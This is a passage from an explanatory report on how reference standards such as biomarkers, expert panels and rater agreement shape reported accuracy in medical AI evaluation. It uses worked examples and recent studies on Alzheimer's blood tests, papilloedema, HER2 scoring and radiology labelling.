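The same thing happens when the biomarker is the reference for a model. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of 800 people with clear biomarker results and 60% of 200 people in the grey zone. Its accuracy across all 1,000 people is 84%, but an evaluator who drops the grey zone will report 90%. Evaluators should say how many people they left out and, if possible, use PET to classify them.

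### Blood tests in 2025 and 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared its first blood test for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease in May 2025 and had cleared four by the end of August 2026, according to Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer's* (2026). The first, Fujirebio's Lumipulse test, measures the ratio of p-tau217 to amyloid. Roche's p-tau181 test followed in October 2025 and can only rule the disease out. In August 2026 the FDA cleared C2N Diagnostics' PrecivityAD2 and, four days later, Roche's Elecsys pTau217. The Alzheimer's Association (2026) describes Elecsys pTau217 as a single-biomarker tool that can rule amyloid pathology in or out.

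The published figures for these tests are hard to compare. *Ruling in, ruling out* reports that the Lumipulse test had a positive predictive value of 91.7% and a negative predictive value of 97.3% in 499 people, but about 20% of them had results in the grey zone. Elecsys pTau217 uses a single cut-off, so everyone gets a positive or negative result. Psychiatric News' *FDA Clears Two New Blood Tests to Detect Alzheimer's in Adults* (2026) reports that these results matched PET in 88% of people with cognitive impairment and 91% of people without it. Elecsys may look worse only because its figures include borderline cases, which the Lumipulse predictive values leave out.

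The 91% is also not much better than the result of calling every unimpaired participant negative. The average p-tau217 levels in *Elecsys pTau217 plasma immunoassay detection of amyloid pathology in clinical cohorts* imply that only about 14% of these participants had a positive PET scan, so calling them all negative would have matched PET in about 86% of cases.

Both of the newest blood tests are for adults who already have cognitive symptoms, and doctors are not supposed to rely on them alone. As a reference for a model, they are also a less direct measure of the disease than PET, because PET was part of the evidence for them.

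### Does a person without symptoms have Alzheimer's disease?

Many people with positive Alzheimer's biomarkers have no symptoms. Aarsland, Sunde and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of Alzheimer's disease pathology in the community*, measured p-tau217 in 11,486 Norwegians. Among those aged 70 or over, the test was positive in 60% of people with dementia, 32.6% of those with mild cognitive impairment and 23.5% of those with normal cognition. Aarsland and colleagues estimate that about 77% of positive results in this age group are correct, although they took the prevalence for this estimate from the same blood test. Autopsies confirm that the pathology can exist without symptoms. In the study by VandeVrede and colleagues, 6 of 16 people assessed as cognitively normal had Alzheimer's pathology when they died, on average about three years later.

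Experts disagree about whether such people have Alzheimer's disease. Under the criteria that an Alzheimer's Association workgroup published in 2024, they do. Jack (2025), in *Revised Criteria for Diagnosis and Staging of Alzheimer's Disease*, argues that biology should define the disease because it is a continuum that begins with changes in the brain and only later causes symptoms. Jack also points out that regulators have now approved treatments that target the pathology, and that some blood tests perform very well. The autopsy studies of clinical diagnosis also support this view, because they show that symptoms are a poor guide to the pathology.

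The International Working Group, another panel of specialists, also published criteria in 2024. It requires both a positive biomarker and symptoms that fit the disease, and describes people who have only the biomarker as "at risk". *From clinical judgment to biology* considers this approach more prudent for clinical practice because not everyone with a positive biomarker develops symptoms, and because results vary with the marker and the laboratory. *Alzheimer's disease* recounts that the Association's workgroup had already conceded in October 2023 that its proposals were not meant as specific guidelines for clinical practice.

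The Swedish study of 70-year-olds provides some support for each side. Of the people whose p-tau217 was high at both examinations, 16.7% had dementia at the second, compared with 1.7% of those who stayed in the low-risk group. The marker therefore identifies people at much higher risk, but most of them did not have dementia five to seven years later. The high-risk group had only about 40 people even at the start, and a longer study might find that many more of them become ill.

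More data would not entirely settle the dispute, because the dispute is partly about whether a disease's name should refer to the state of a person's brain or to an illness. The two sides agree on much, including when to prescribe drugs against amyloid. But Frisoni (2026), in *International Work Group (IWG)*, insists that the differences are not "just semantics" and calls for a single definition.

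The choice of definition can change a model's score considerably. In the Norwegian study, 10% of people aged 70 or over had a positive biomarker with no impairment, 10.4% had one with mild impairment, and 9.8% had one with dementia. Among 1,000 people in this age group, 302 have the disease under the Association's criteria, and at most 202 under the Working Group's. The table uses 202, which is correct only if all of those people have symptoms that fit the disease.

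| Model | Definition | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everyone with a positive biomarker | Biomarker alone | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Biomarker and symptoms | 100% | 87% | 67% |
| Flags only those who also have symptoms | Biomarker alone | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| | Biomarker and symptoms | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each model makes no errors under one definition and 100 under the other. The choice of definition matters most for models that screen the general population. At a memory clinic nearly everyone has symptoms, so the two definitions mostly include the same patients, except those whose symptoms suggest a different disease.

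### Swollen optic discs and pressure in the skull

For some conditions, a suitable measurement exists but evaluators rarely use it. *Papilloedema* is swelling of the optic disc, where the optic nerve enters the eye. It results from raised pressure inside the skull, which can be life-threatening. A model that recognised the swelling in a retinal photograph could help hospitals without a brain scanner.

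Rambabu, Edmiston and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting papilloedema as a marker of raised intracranial pressure using artificial intelligence*, reviewed 19 deep-learning systems for this task. In 12 of them, ophthalmologists or other expert clinicians set the reference standard. Only one used brain imaging or a direct measurement of pressure, counting children as positive if imaging showed a lesion that was raising intracranial pressure or if lumbar puncture pressure was above 28 centimetres of water. Two further studies with simpler machine learning also used lumbar puncture pressure. Some of the experts may have known their patients' scans and pressure readings, but the reviewers found that studies often described their reference standards poorly.

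The ten studies with enough data had a pooled sensitivity of 87% and specificity of 90%. Where the reference was an expert's opinion of the photograph, the model and the expert may both have mistaken similar-looking conditions for papilloedema. A pressure measurement would reveal many of these shared errors, as CT scans did for dental X-rays.

The figures are also a poor measure of how many patients with raised pressure a model would find, because the optic disc can look normal when the pressure has risen suddenly, for example after a haemorrhage or a head injury. If half of the patients with raised pressure have papilloedema, a model that detects 87% of papilloedema and flags nobody else would find only about 44% of the patients with raised pressure.

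Lumbar pressure is also an imperfect reference, because it fluctuates and is measured only once. Studies would usually need a different reference standard for healthy people (differential verification), since doctors have no good reason to perform lumbar punctures on them. But for a claim about raised pressure, even a small set of patients with measured pressures would be more informative than a larger set of expert opinions about photographs.

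## How do expert panels produce a reference standard?

When there is no suitable outcome or biomarker, evaluators often use a panel of experts. Combining several opinions removes many of the mistakes a single expert would make. It does little to correct mistakes the experts share, and the final label does not show where they disagreed.

### One reader, a vote or an adjudicator

The simplest reference is one reader's opinion. If that reader is right in 85% of cases, a perfect model would appear to be 85% accurate. A model that has learned to imitate the reader could score higher than the perfect model.

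A majority vote among three such readers is right if at least two of them are right. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.94.

Real readers often make the same mistakes. Suppose one case in ten, such as a tumour hidden behind the heart, misleads every reader, and each reader is right in about 94% of the other cases. Each reader is still right 85% of the time overall, but combining their opinions helps less.

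| Procedure | Accuracy if errors are independent | Accuracy if one case in ten misleads every reader |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Majority of three | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Majority of five | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Two readers, with an equally skilled adjudicator for disagreements | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Two readers, with an adjudicator who is never wrong | 0.98 | 0.90 |

In the last column, adding readers cannot raise the accuracy above 0.90. Even a perfect adjudicator does not help, because the readers agree on the misleading cases and the adjudicator never sees them. An adjudicator does save work, since one is needed only when the first two readers disagree, which happens in about a quarter of cases if their errors are independent. But *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should treat the adjudicator's label as just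 another expert's opinion, because a different adjudicator might have decided differently. This is consistent with the table, where an adjudicator who is no better than the readers gives the same accuracy as a vote of three.

A dataset that records only the majority label also doesn't show how close each vote was. With three independent readers who are each right 85% of the time, the vote is unanimous in 62% of cases, and the label is then right more than 99% of the time. In the other 38%, the label is right only 85% of the time, because two opposing votes cancel out and leave one reader's opinion.

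Voting can make the reference worse on difficult cases. If only 40% of radiologists would recognise a subtle fracture, a panel of three deciding by majority vote would find it 35% of the time, and a panel of five 32%. A model that found the fracture would usually be scored as wrong.

Elangovan and colleagues studied close votes using 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert, which five radiologists had labelled. Three other radiologists matched the majority label about 95% of the time when the five were unanimous, but only 63% when they had split three to two. Close votes also hid differences between radiologists and AI. For spotting medical devices such as tubes, the three radiologists had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value) of 0.98 on the unanimous images, more than 0.22 above GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. On images with a three-to-two split, the radiologists' score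 fell to 0.72, slightly below the models'. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement.

Some evaluators discard close votes instead. *Fully automated artificial intelligence solution* tested software that scores HER2, a protein that helps doctors choose drugs for breast cancer. Its reference required at least four of five specialists to agree. The software matched this reference on 92.1% of slides, while the specialists' average agreement with one another across all 120 slides was 72.4%. The strict rule leaves out the slides that divided the specialists, so these figures do not show that the software was more consistent than they were. Dropping grey-zone patients from a blood test study raises measured accuracy in the same way.

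### Discussion to consensus

Discussion can recover a finding that a vote would miss. If anyone who sees the fracture that 40% of radiologists recognise can persuade the others, a panel of three will find it 78% of the time, compared with 35% for a vote. But readers can also persuade each other of mistakes. If each reader wrongly reports a fracture in 10% of healthy patients and always convinces the others, the panel's false positive rate is 27%, compared with 3% for a vote. Real discussions presumably fall between these extremes.

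One confident or senior member's opinion may appear to be the judgement of the whole panel, because the final label does not show who persuaded whom. Evaluators can reduce this problem by having members record their opinions separately before they meet.

A panel's decision may also depend on the particular meeting. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), three readers graded knee X-rays independently and then discussed their disagreements. The panel sometimes gave different final grades to images that had received identical sets of initial ratings. The readers may have had good reasons, but nobody could reproduce the final grades from the initial ratings alone.

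### A panel with more information than the model

Giving the panel better evidence can remove errors that adding more readers cannot. In the example above, a CT scan that showed the hidden tumours would remove the 0.90 limit. Labels made with the CT scan suit a claim that a model detects lung disease, but not a claim that it finds what is visible on an X-ray. A panel can support both claims by recording one judgement from the X-ray alone and another after seeing the scan.

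*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) provides some evidence that missing information also causes disagreement. HealthBench is a dataset for evaluating language models' answers to health questions. Physicians judged whether each answer met a stated criterion and disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. For 8,526 of these cases, a separate group process had classified the uncertainty in the question.

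| Uncertainty in the question | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Missing context or unclear wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while medical ambiguity made almost no difference. This suggests that evaluators should check whether the experts have enough information before recruiting more of them. However, these categories explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. The result for medical ambiguity also may not apply to diagnosis, because physicians can agree that an answer should admit uncertainty without agreeing on what is wrong with the patient.

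### When a different panel gives a different result

Baltay and colleagues tested whether the choice of reference would change the conclusion of a study of AI assistance. They asked 51 high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with an AI classifier and once without. They first scored the answers against labels from a public repository. By those labels, assistance raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain.

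They then used the labels from their own panel, a radiologist and two trainees. The panel judged 23 of the 50 images indeterminate, and they left these out of the main analysis. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant. The table shows how much assistance multiplied the odds of a correct answer under each way of scoring.

| Reference | Images | Odds ratio | p-value |
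|---|---|---|---|
| Public labels | 50 | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| Public labels, without the 23 indeterminate images | 27 | 1.14 | 0.087 |
| Panel, without the 23 indeterminate images | 27 | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| Panel, counting indeterminate images as healthy | 50 | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| Panel, counting indeterminate images as osteoarthritis | 50 | 1.11 | 0.271 |

On the same 27 images, the two references gave almost the same result, so most of the change in the main analysis came from dropping images rather than correcting labels. The benefit measured against the public labels was largest on the 23 images that the panel found indeterminate (odds ratio 1.37). The researchers had trained the classifier on labels from the same repository, so on these images it may simply have steered students towards the repository's answers.

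The assistance may still have helped. On the 27 images, balanced accuracy rose from 76.4% to 81.0%, nearly as large a gain as under the public labels, although only six of those knees were healthy. The study also does not establish that the new panel was right. Its members' initial ratings had a kappa of only 0.18 on the five-grade scale and 0.38 for the presence or absence of osteoarthritis, and they gave higher grades on average than the repository did. Baltay and colleagues therefore claim only that the conclusion depended on which of two expert references they used.

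In *Examination of Pathologist–AI Interactions and Their Impact on Pathologist Accuracy*, Shamshoian, Shanis and colleagues (2026) had 20 pathologists score HER2 in 200 breast cancer cases with and without an AI system, while five other experts provided the reference scores. They found that the system's measured accuracy was "highly dependent on reference panel composition". An earlier report of the study, *Impact of a machine learning-powered algorithm on pathologist HER2 IHC scoring*, says that pathologists' agreement was below 70% in a significant fraction of cases.

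Replacing one member can change the labels even if the new member is equally skilled. In the example of three independent readers who are each right 85% of the time, a replacement would change the majority label in about 6.5% of cases. These changes could easily reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores.

The HealthBench analysis is compatible with this, even though differences in how strict physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to individual cases. Two physicians can be equally strict on average and still disagree about many cases, so replacing one with the other could change many labels without changing the overall pass rate. Some of the case-specific variation may also come from physicians being inconsistent with themselves, which cannot be measured here because no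 physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-read breast biopsies with atypia (abnormal-looking cells) repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Averages can hide such changes. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (Olayinka, 2026) compared one AI system's output with labels from five readers, who marked cell nuclei on breast cancer slides first without suggestions from an algorithm and later with them. The suggestions came from a different AI system, and the evaluated system's output stayed the same throughout.

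The AI agreed with 54.7% of the labels both with and without suggestions. Yet when the same reader judged the same location twice, 19.6% of the 5,188 pairs of labels changed from agreeing with the AI to disagreeing, or the reverse. The changes almost cancelled out, with 515 in favour of the AI and 503 against it, so an evaluator who saw only the two averages would wrongly conclude that the labels were stable. These results do not show that the suggestions caused the changes, because the readers always worked without suggestions first and might have changed some answers anyway. The data also came from only five slides.

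### When the model is one of its own judges

A panel is not independent of the model if the model's output helps determine the labels. In *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025) criticise a study that compared commercial AI software with 11 radiologists on 50 sets of X-rays of dogs and cats. The study labelled each finding as normal or abnormal by the majority opinion of the participating radiologists and the AI. The software's answers were therefore judged against labels they had helped determine, which is a direct form of incorporation bias.

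This bias is larger the more often the AI's vote decides the label. Suppose the reference combines an AI's vote with those of two independent radiologists who are each right 85% of the time. An AI that answered at random would appear to be right 63% of the time, because its vote decides the label whenever the radiologists disagree. With four radiologists, its score would be 55%. The veterinary study averaged just under six radiologists per case, so the bias was probably small overall but larger for findings they disagreed on.

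Even with this advantage, the software's sensitivity was only 0.688. Its overall accuracy is less informative because 84% of the findings were normal. Joslyn and colleagues recommend using consensus readings supported by clinical outcomes.

A study can easily leave a participant's own vote out of the reference for that participant. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), a study of radiologists, built each radiologist's reference from the average judgement of at least six others, using only readings made without AI assistance.

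That last precaution matters because a model can influence a panel's labels even when its output isn't counted as a vote. In *AI-Assisted Scoring Improves Interobserver Agreement in Breast Cancer Biomarker Evaluation*, pathologists' kappa for HER2 rose from 0.46 to 1.00 when they used the same AI tool. This would be useful if the tool were accurate, but perfect agreement isn't evidence that it was. If these pathologists formed the reference panel for that tool, their labels would largely repeat its output.

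### Keeping the disagreement

Evaluators can also keep the experts' different answers instead of reducing them to one label. If three of five dermatologists diagnose eczema and two diagnose psoriasis, evaluators can weight eczema at 0.6 and psoriasis at 0.4. A model that answers eczema then scores 0.6 for that case.

Suppose five dermatologists agree on 60 of 100 images and split three to two on the other 40. Model A always chooses the majority diagnosis. Model B does so on the unanimous images but chooses the minority diagnosis on the rest.

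| Reference | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 60% |
| Weighted by votes | 84% | 76% |

When the vote is the reference standard, model A looks perfect and 40 reasonable answers from model B count as errors. Elangovan and colleagues cite work in dermatology by Stutz and colleagues, who found that ignoring this kind of uncertainty overstates a model's performance.

Each expert can also give more than one answer. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) uses dermatologists' partly ranked lists of possible diagnoses and converts the lists for each case into a "plausibility" for each diagnosis. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) points out that the AUC can be extended to labels like these. In effect, a case with a weight of 0.6 counts as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one.

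The same idea works for outlines drawn on images. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) describes references that include every pixel marked by any expert, only those marked by all of them, or those marked by a majority. These three rules can produce outlines of very different sizes. Another option is to record the share of experts who marked each pixel and penalise a model less where they disagreed. Methods such as Dawid–Skene and STAPLE weight the experts by their estimated accuracy.

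The weights describe the experts' opinions, not the probability that the patient has the disease. If every dermatologist mistakes a melanoma for a harmless mole, the label "harmless mole" gets a weight of 1. The weights are also crude when the panel is small. In HealthBench, 94% of cases had only two graders, so their weights could only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

Another approach is to compare a model's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, propose two such measures, the Relative Precision and Relative Recall of Algorithmic Diagnostics (RPAD and RRAD). Both have the form

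[(1 − H) × best model–expert agreement + H × average model–expert agreement] / [(1 − H) × worst expert–expert agreement + H × average expert–expert agreement].

For RPAD, agreement is the share of all pairs of diagnoses, one from each list, that match. For RRAD, it is the share of cases in which the two lists have at least one diagnosis in common. The evaluator chooses H, a "hardness" setting between 0 and 1. At H = 1, a score above 1 means the model agrees with the experts more than they agree with each other on average. H = 0 is much more lenient, because it compares the model's best match with the agreement between the two experts who agree least.

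Kopanichuk and colleagues had seven resident physicians each suggest three diagnoses for 360 medical conversations. At H = 1, DeepSeek-V3 had an RPAD of 1.15 for its top diagnosis and an RRAD of 1.16 for its top three, the highest of the eight models tested. Llama-405B scored 0.88 and 0.92. At H = 0, all eight models passed on RPAD and six passed on RRAD.

A score above 1 does not show that a model is more accurate than the physicians. In the earlier example where one case in ten misleads every reader, two readers agree 91% of the time. A perfect model would agree with each of them only 85% of the time and score 0.94 at H = 1. A model that shared their mistakes on the misleading cases but made no others would score 1.05. In at least half of the conversations, the person playing the patient knew which disease to act out, so comparing against the script would have provided a check independent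 of the seven physicians.

Olayinka estimates how likely the AI is to agree with a *future reader*, meaning a new reader with qualifications similar to those of the readers in the study. A buyer can use this estimate to judge how often a tool will match the next pathologist, without deciding which pathologist is right. But a small panel gives little information about readers outside it. With five readers, the estimate was about 53% under one statistical model and 58% under another, and it ranged from 41% to 65% across the main alternative assumptions.

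## What is lost when a study does not report how far its raters agreed?

A model's score against human labels is hard to interpret unless the reader knows how consistently people assign those labels. A model that matches one expert on 90% of cases has room to improve if two experts would agree on 99%, but the same score should make a reader suspicious if they would agree on only 75%. To measure agreement, researchers need at least two independent labels for each case, recorded before any discussion or adjudication.

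### Measures of agreement

*Percent agreement* is the share of cases that two raters label the same way. It can be high even if the raters are careless. When most patients are healthy, two raters who hardly look at the images will both answer "healthy" most of the time.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose that two radiologists, A and B, each read the same 200 X-rays.

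| | B positive | B negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A positive | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| A negative | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Radiologists A and B agree on 170 of the 200 X-rays, or 85%. A calls 25% of the X-rays positive and B calls 20%. If their answers were unrelated, both would say "positive" for 0.25 × 0.20, or 5%, and "negative" for 0.75 × 0.80, or 60%. Chance agreement is therefore 65%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.57. If each radiologist had called only 10% of the X-rays positive, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.17.

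*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to three or more raters. For each case, it takes the share of rater pairs that agree, then averages that share over all cases. If two of three raters call a case positive, one of the three pairs agrees, so the case counts as one third. Chance agreement is estimated from how often the whole group used each label.

*Krippendorff's alpha* has the same form as kappa but also works when some ratings are missing. On an ordered scale, it can give less weight to a disagreement between grades 2 and 3 than to one between grades 0 and 4.

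*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), an audit of how papers on natural language processing (NLP) describe their human labelling, shows how much correcting for chance agreement matters. Pairs of coders independently extracted the same details from papers covering 71 labelling tasks. They agreed 88.7% of the time on which agreement statistic a paper used, and 88.7% of the time on whether it gave the annotators' country of origin. Alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.815 for the first question but −0.052 for the second, because papers so rarely gave a country of origin that chance alone would have produced about 89% agreement. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that alpha is unstable with so few positive cases, so the negative value is not a sign of serious disagreement, but the 88.7% agreement on country of origin is not evidence of the coders' skill either.

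For measurements such as the diameter of a tumour, researchers usually report the *intraclass correlation*, which is the share of the variance in the measurements that reflects real differences between patients. This is the reliability used in the correction for noisy biomarkers. If the true diameters have a variance of 16 and differences between readers add a variance of 4, the intraclass correlation is 16/20, or 0.80.

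This statistic has several versions. Some count it as disagreement if one reader always measures 2 millimetres more than another, and others ignore such constant differences. The result can describe a single reader or the average of several. If the figure for one reader is 0.50, the figure for the average of three is 0.75, so the individual readers in a study that gives only "0.75" could be quite unreliable.

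### Equal skill can give very different kappas

The kappa that two raters should expect depends on their skill and on how common the condition is. Suppose that both have sensitivity Se and specificity Sp, that their errors are independent given the patient's true state, and that a proportion p of patients have the condition. Each rater then calls a share q of the cases positive, where

q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp).

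Both raters call a case positive with probability p·Se² + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)². If their answers were unrelated, this probability would be q². The difference between the two simplifies to p(1 − p)(Se + Sp − 1)². Because the raters call the same share of cases positive, kappa is this difference divided by its largest possible value, q(1 − q):

expected kappa = p(1 − p)(Se + Sp − 1)² / [q(1 − q)].

The table applies the formula to two raters who both have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85.

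| Prevalence | Share each rater calls positive | Percent agreement | Expected kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 74.5% | 0.49 |
| 30% | 36% | 74.5% | 0.45 |
| 10% | 22% | 74.5% | 0.26 |
| 1% | 16% | 74.5% | 0.04 |

Many studies describe their kappa using a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and 0 to 0.20 is "slight". On this scale, agreement between the raters in the table would be moderate, fair or slight depending only on which patients they saw. Fixed minimums have the same weakness. *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?* (Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker, 2022) cites recommended minimums of 0.6 for medical research and 0.67 for computational linguistics. To reach 0.6, two equally skilled raters would each need to be right about 89% of the time at a prevalence of 50%, but about 95% of the time at a prevalence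 of 10%.

The fall in kappa does reflect a real problem with the labels. At a prevalence of 10%, only 39% of the cases that one of these raters calls positive have the condition, so the labels are a worse reference for finding sick patients even though the rater is as skilled as before. A low kappa therefore does not prove that the raters are poor. To tell whether poor raters or low prevalence explains it, a reader needs to know what share of cases each rater called positive.

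### What a reader can work out from an agreement figure

Suppose that half of the patients have a disease, and that the two radiologists who read their scans have a kappa of 0.49. One of the radiologists provides the reference labels. Assume that the two are equally skilled, that each one's sensitivity equals their specificity, and that they err independently. We can then calculate from kappa that each is right in (1 + √0.49)/2, or 85%, of cases.

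A perfect model would therefore score 85% against this reference. A model that scores 90% must share some of the radiologist's errors. The radiologist is wrong in 15% of cases, but the model disagrees with the radiologist in only 10%, so both are wrong in at least 5% of cases, which is at least a third of the radiologist's errors. The model's true accuracy could be anywhere from 75% to 95%.

If the radiologists tend to make the same mistakes, those shared mistakes raise their agreement. Each radiologist would then be right less than 85% of the time, and a perfect model would score even lower.

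The conclusion is weaker if the radiologists differ in skill. Two radiologists who are right 95% and 77% of the time would also have a kappa of 0.49, and a score of 0.90 against the better one would be unremarkable. How the labels were combined also matters. A majority vote of three independent readers who are each right 85% of the time is right 94% of the time. A model that is right 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to theirs, would score about 0.90 against that vote.

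When a study doesn't report how far its raters agreed, readers can't tell how far a model's score might be from its true accuracy. If the reference standard is right 99% of the time, a score of 0.90 means the true accuracy is between 89% and 91%. If it is right only 85% of the time, the range is ten times as wide.

### How often the figure is missing

The audit of dental AI by Alkhattab and Bokhary gives the most detailed count for a medical task. The table covers its 44 studies.

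| What the study reported about its own labels | Studies |
|---|---|
| An agreement statistic | 17 |
| A consensus procedure but no statistic | 7 |
| A statistic, but for something other than the reference labels | 3 |
| Nothing about agreement | 17 |

For 27 of the 44 studies, a reader has neither an agreement statistic nor an estimate of the labels' sensitivity. Seven studies did not state how many people labelled the images. Among the others, the median number of labellers was two.

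The omission is serious because 34 of the 44 references were a person's reading of the same image or could not be established, and the accuracy of a reading depends on the reader. Of the eight independent references, five used cone-beam CT to check an ordinary X-ray and one used tissue. The other two used the outcome of treatment three or nine years later, which tests prognosis rather than detection. None of the 11 models that took cone-beam CT as input had an independent reference. The median dataset had only 312 images, and only five studies tested their model on data from outside the developers' institution.

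A reader also can't assume that the unreported agreement was high. In the largest comparison that Alkhattab and Bokhary cite, a radiologist and a root-canal specialist read 1,717 dental X-rays without seeing each other's answers. They disagreed on 22% of teeth and had a kappa of 0.56. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 50%, which means the specialists called roughly half of the teeth diseased. The formula for balanced classes therefore applies, and it gives each specialist an accuracy of about 87% at best. A model that scored 92% against one of them would probably be repeating that specialist's errors.

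In another study, six observers read 150 X-rays of molars twice, and their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was only 0.34 the first time and 0.35 the second. Among the audited studies that reported agreement, the lowest value was 0.27.

Alkhattab and Bokhary describe their audit as a narrative review, and its 44 studies may not represent the whole field. They coded the studies in a single pass with help from an AI model, Claude Opus 5, and then checked each classification of a reference standard against the study's own wording. They acknowledge that the audit has no agreement figure for its own labels, because no second person coded the studies independently. They did publish the sentences behind their decisions, so others can check those decisions.

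Agreement figures are also often missing in language research, where people label text or judge a model's answers. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers at the field's main venues. They found no agreement statistic for 502 of the 766 tasks from 2018 to 2021 (66%) and 1,103 of the 1,901 tasks from 2022 to 2025 (58%).

These percentages overstate the problem because they include tasks where agreement does not apply, such as those with a single annotator. But the figure for the whole period is still about 55% after excluding the 303 tasks in which people wrote free text. Omissions are also more common where they do the most harm, in papers that used people to judge a model's output. These papers were less likely to report any quality check, such as an agreement statistic or annotator training, than papers that used people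 to build a dataset.

When this audit labeled which agreement statistic each paper used, alpha was 0.815 between human coders and 0.735 between Gemini and the final human labels. The audit's counts will therefore contain some errors, but probably not enough to change the conclusion that papers often don't report agreement.

In *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2020) checked whether machine learning papers in social computing reported rater agreement and other details of their labelling, and found "wide divergence" among them. A broader follow-up, covered in VentureBeat's *Data labeling for AI research is highly inconsistent, study finds*, found that a "plurality" of papers did not report who had done the labelling.

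In 2022, Wong and colleagues showed what readers can miss when a study does not report how far its raters agreed. An earlier project had used a program to flag possibly mislabeled test items in well-known image and text benchmarks. Five online workers then checked each item, and the majority decided whether the original label was correct. Wong and colleagues took nine sets of these items, repeated the checks with new workers, and compared the two sets of majority decisions.

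Taking a majority vote gave each item a single label but did not make the text labels repeatable. For a set of newsgroup posts, the two majorities agreed on 76.3% of items, but chance alone would have given 74.2%, and alpha was 0.075. Two sets of reviews did no better. The six image sets had higher alphas, between 0.38 and 0.58.

Using better-qualified workers raised agreement in every set, but by very different amounts. In a trial with up to 100 items from each set, alpha rose from 0.07 to 0.64 for Amazon reviews but only from 0.435 to 0.444 for ImageNet photographs. These results show that a majority vote of five workers can be close to random on hard cases, and that readers cannot tell this from the final labels. They do not show how reliable the full benchmarks are, because the earlier project had picked out suspicious items.

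### Keeping the first readings

Readers cannot tell how far raters agreed from the number of raters alone. Bowness, Metcalfe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for ultrasound scanning in regional anaesthesia*, found that between one and 15 people had supplied the reference standard in the studies they reviewed. Often it was unclear whether several people had judged each image or each person had labelled a separate batch. Agreement cannot be calculated if no two people labelled the same image.

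Reporting how far raters agreed helps readers judge how much of a model's apparent error could come from disagreement among the raters. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models with the consensus diagnosis of three senior specialists for 184 patients in emergency intensive care. The specialists had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82. Kappa is never higher than percent agreement, so they agreed in at least 82% of comparisons. The best model's first diagnosis matched the consensus in only 64% of cases, so disagreement among the specialists can explain only part of its shortfall.

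The 0.82 may be slightly too high, because Zheng and colleagues excluded patients whose diagnosis was still in dispute after a meeting of specialists. But they excluded only 15 of 199 patients in total, so the effect cannot have been large.

In *Doctorina MedBench*, Kozlova, Salavei and colleagues (2026) could not calculate agreement for their benchmark of 254 invented medical cases. At least two physicians had reviewed each case, but the team kept the final labels without a complete record of earlier disagreements. The team rightly did not estimate agreement from the final labels, which do not show where the physicians had disagreed.

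The omission matters more for the list of other diagnoses a doctor should consider than for the main diagnosis, because whoever invents a patient can decide what is wrong with them. The company's own system named 47% of the diagnoses on these lists, compared with 24% for GPT-5 with a one-sentence instruction. That 47% is close to human performance if a second physician would have named only half of the diagnoses, but poor if they would have named nearly all of them. The only way to find out now is to have new physicians label the cases again.

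Researchers may not treat agreement as a result worth reporting, even when they have independent readings. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service*, Nechaev, Kashtanova and colleagues (2025) tested software that looks for 16 kinds of abnormality on chest and abdominal CT scans. Two senior radiologists reviewed all 229 scans independently, then settled their differences to produce the reference. Nechaev and colleagues write that measuring variability between readers "was not a primary objective".

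Knowing how often the two senior radiologists who set the reference agreed would have helped to explain the study's main finding. The software had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.78 to 0.81 for four other radiologists. Each of those four missed between 470 and 562 findings that were in the reference but recorded no more than 27 that were not. The four may have overlooked hundreds of abnormalities, or the senior pair may have recorded minor findings that most radiologists would not mention. The second explanation would be more plausible if the senior pair had often disagreed about such findings in their first readings.

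### Raters can agree and still be wrong

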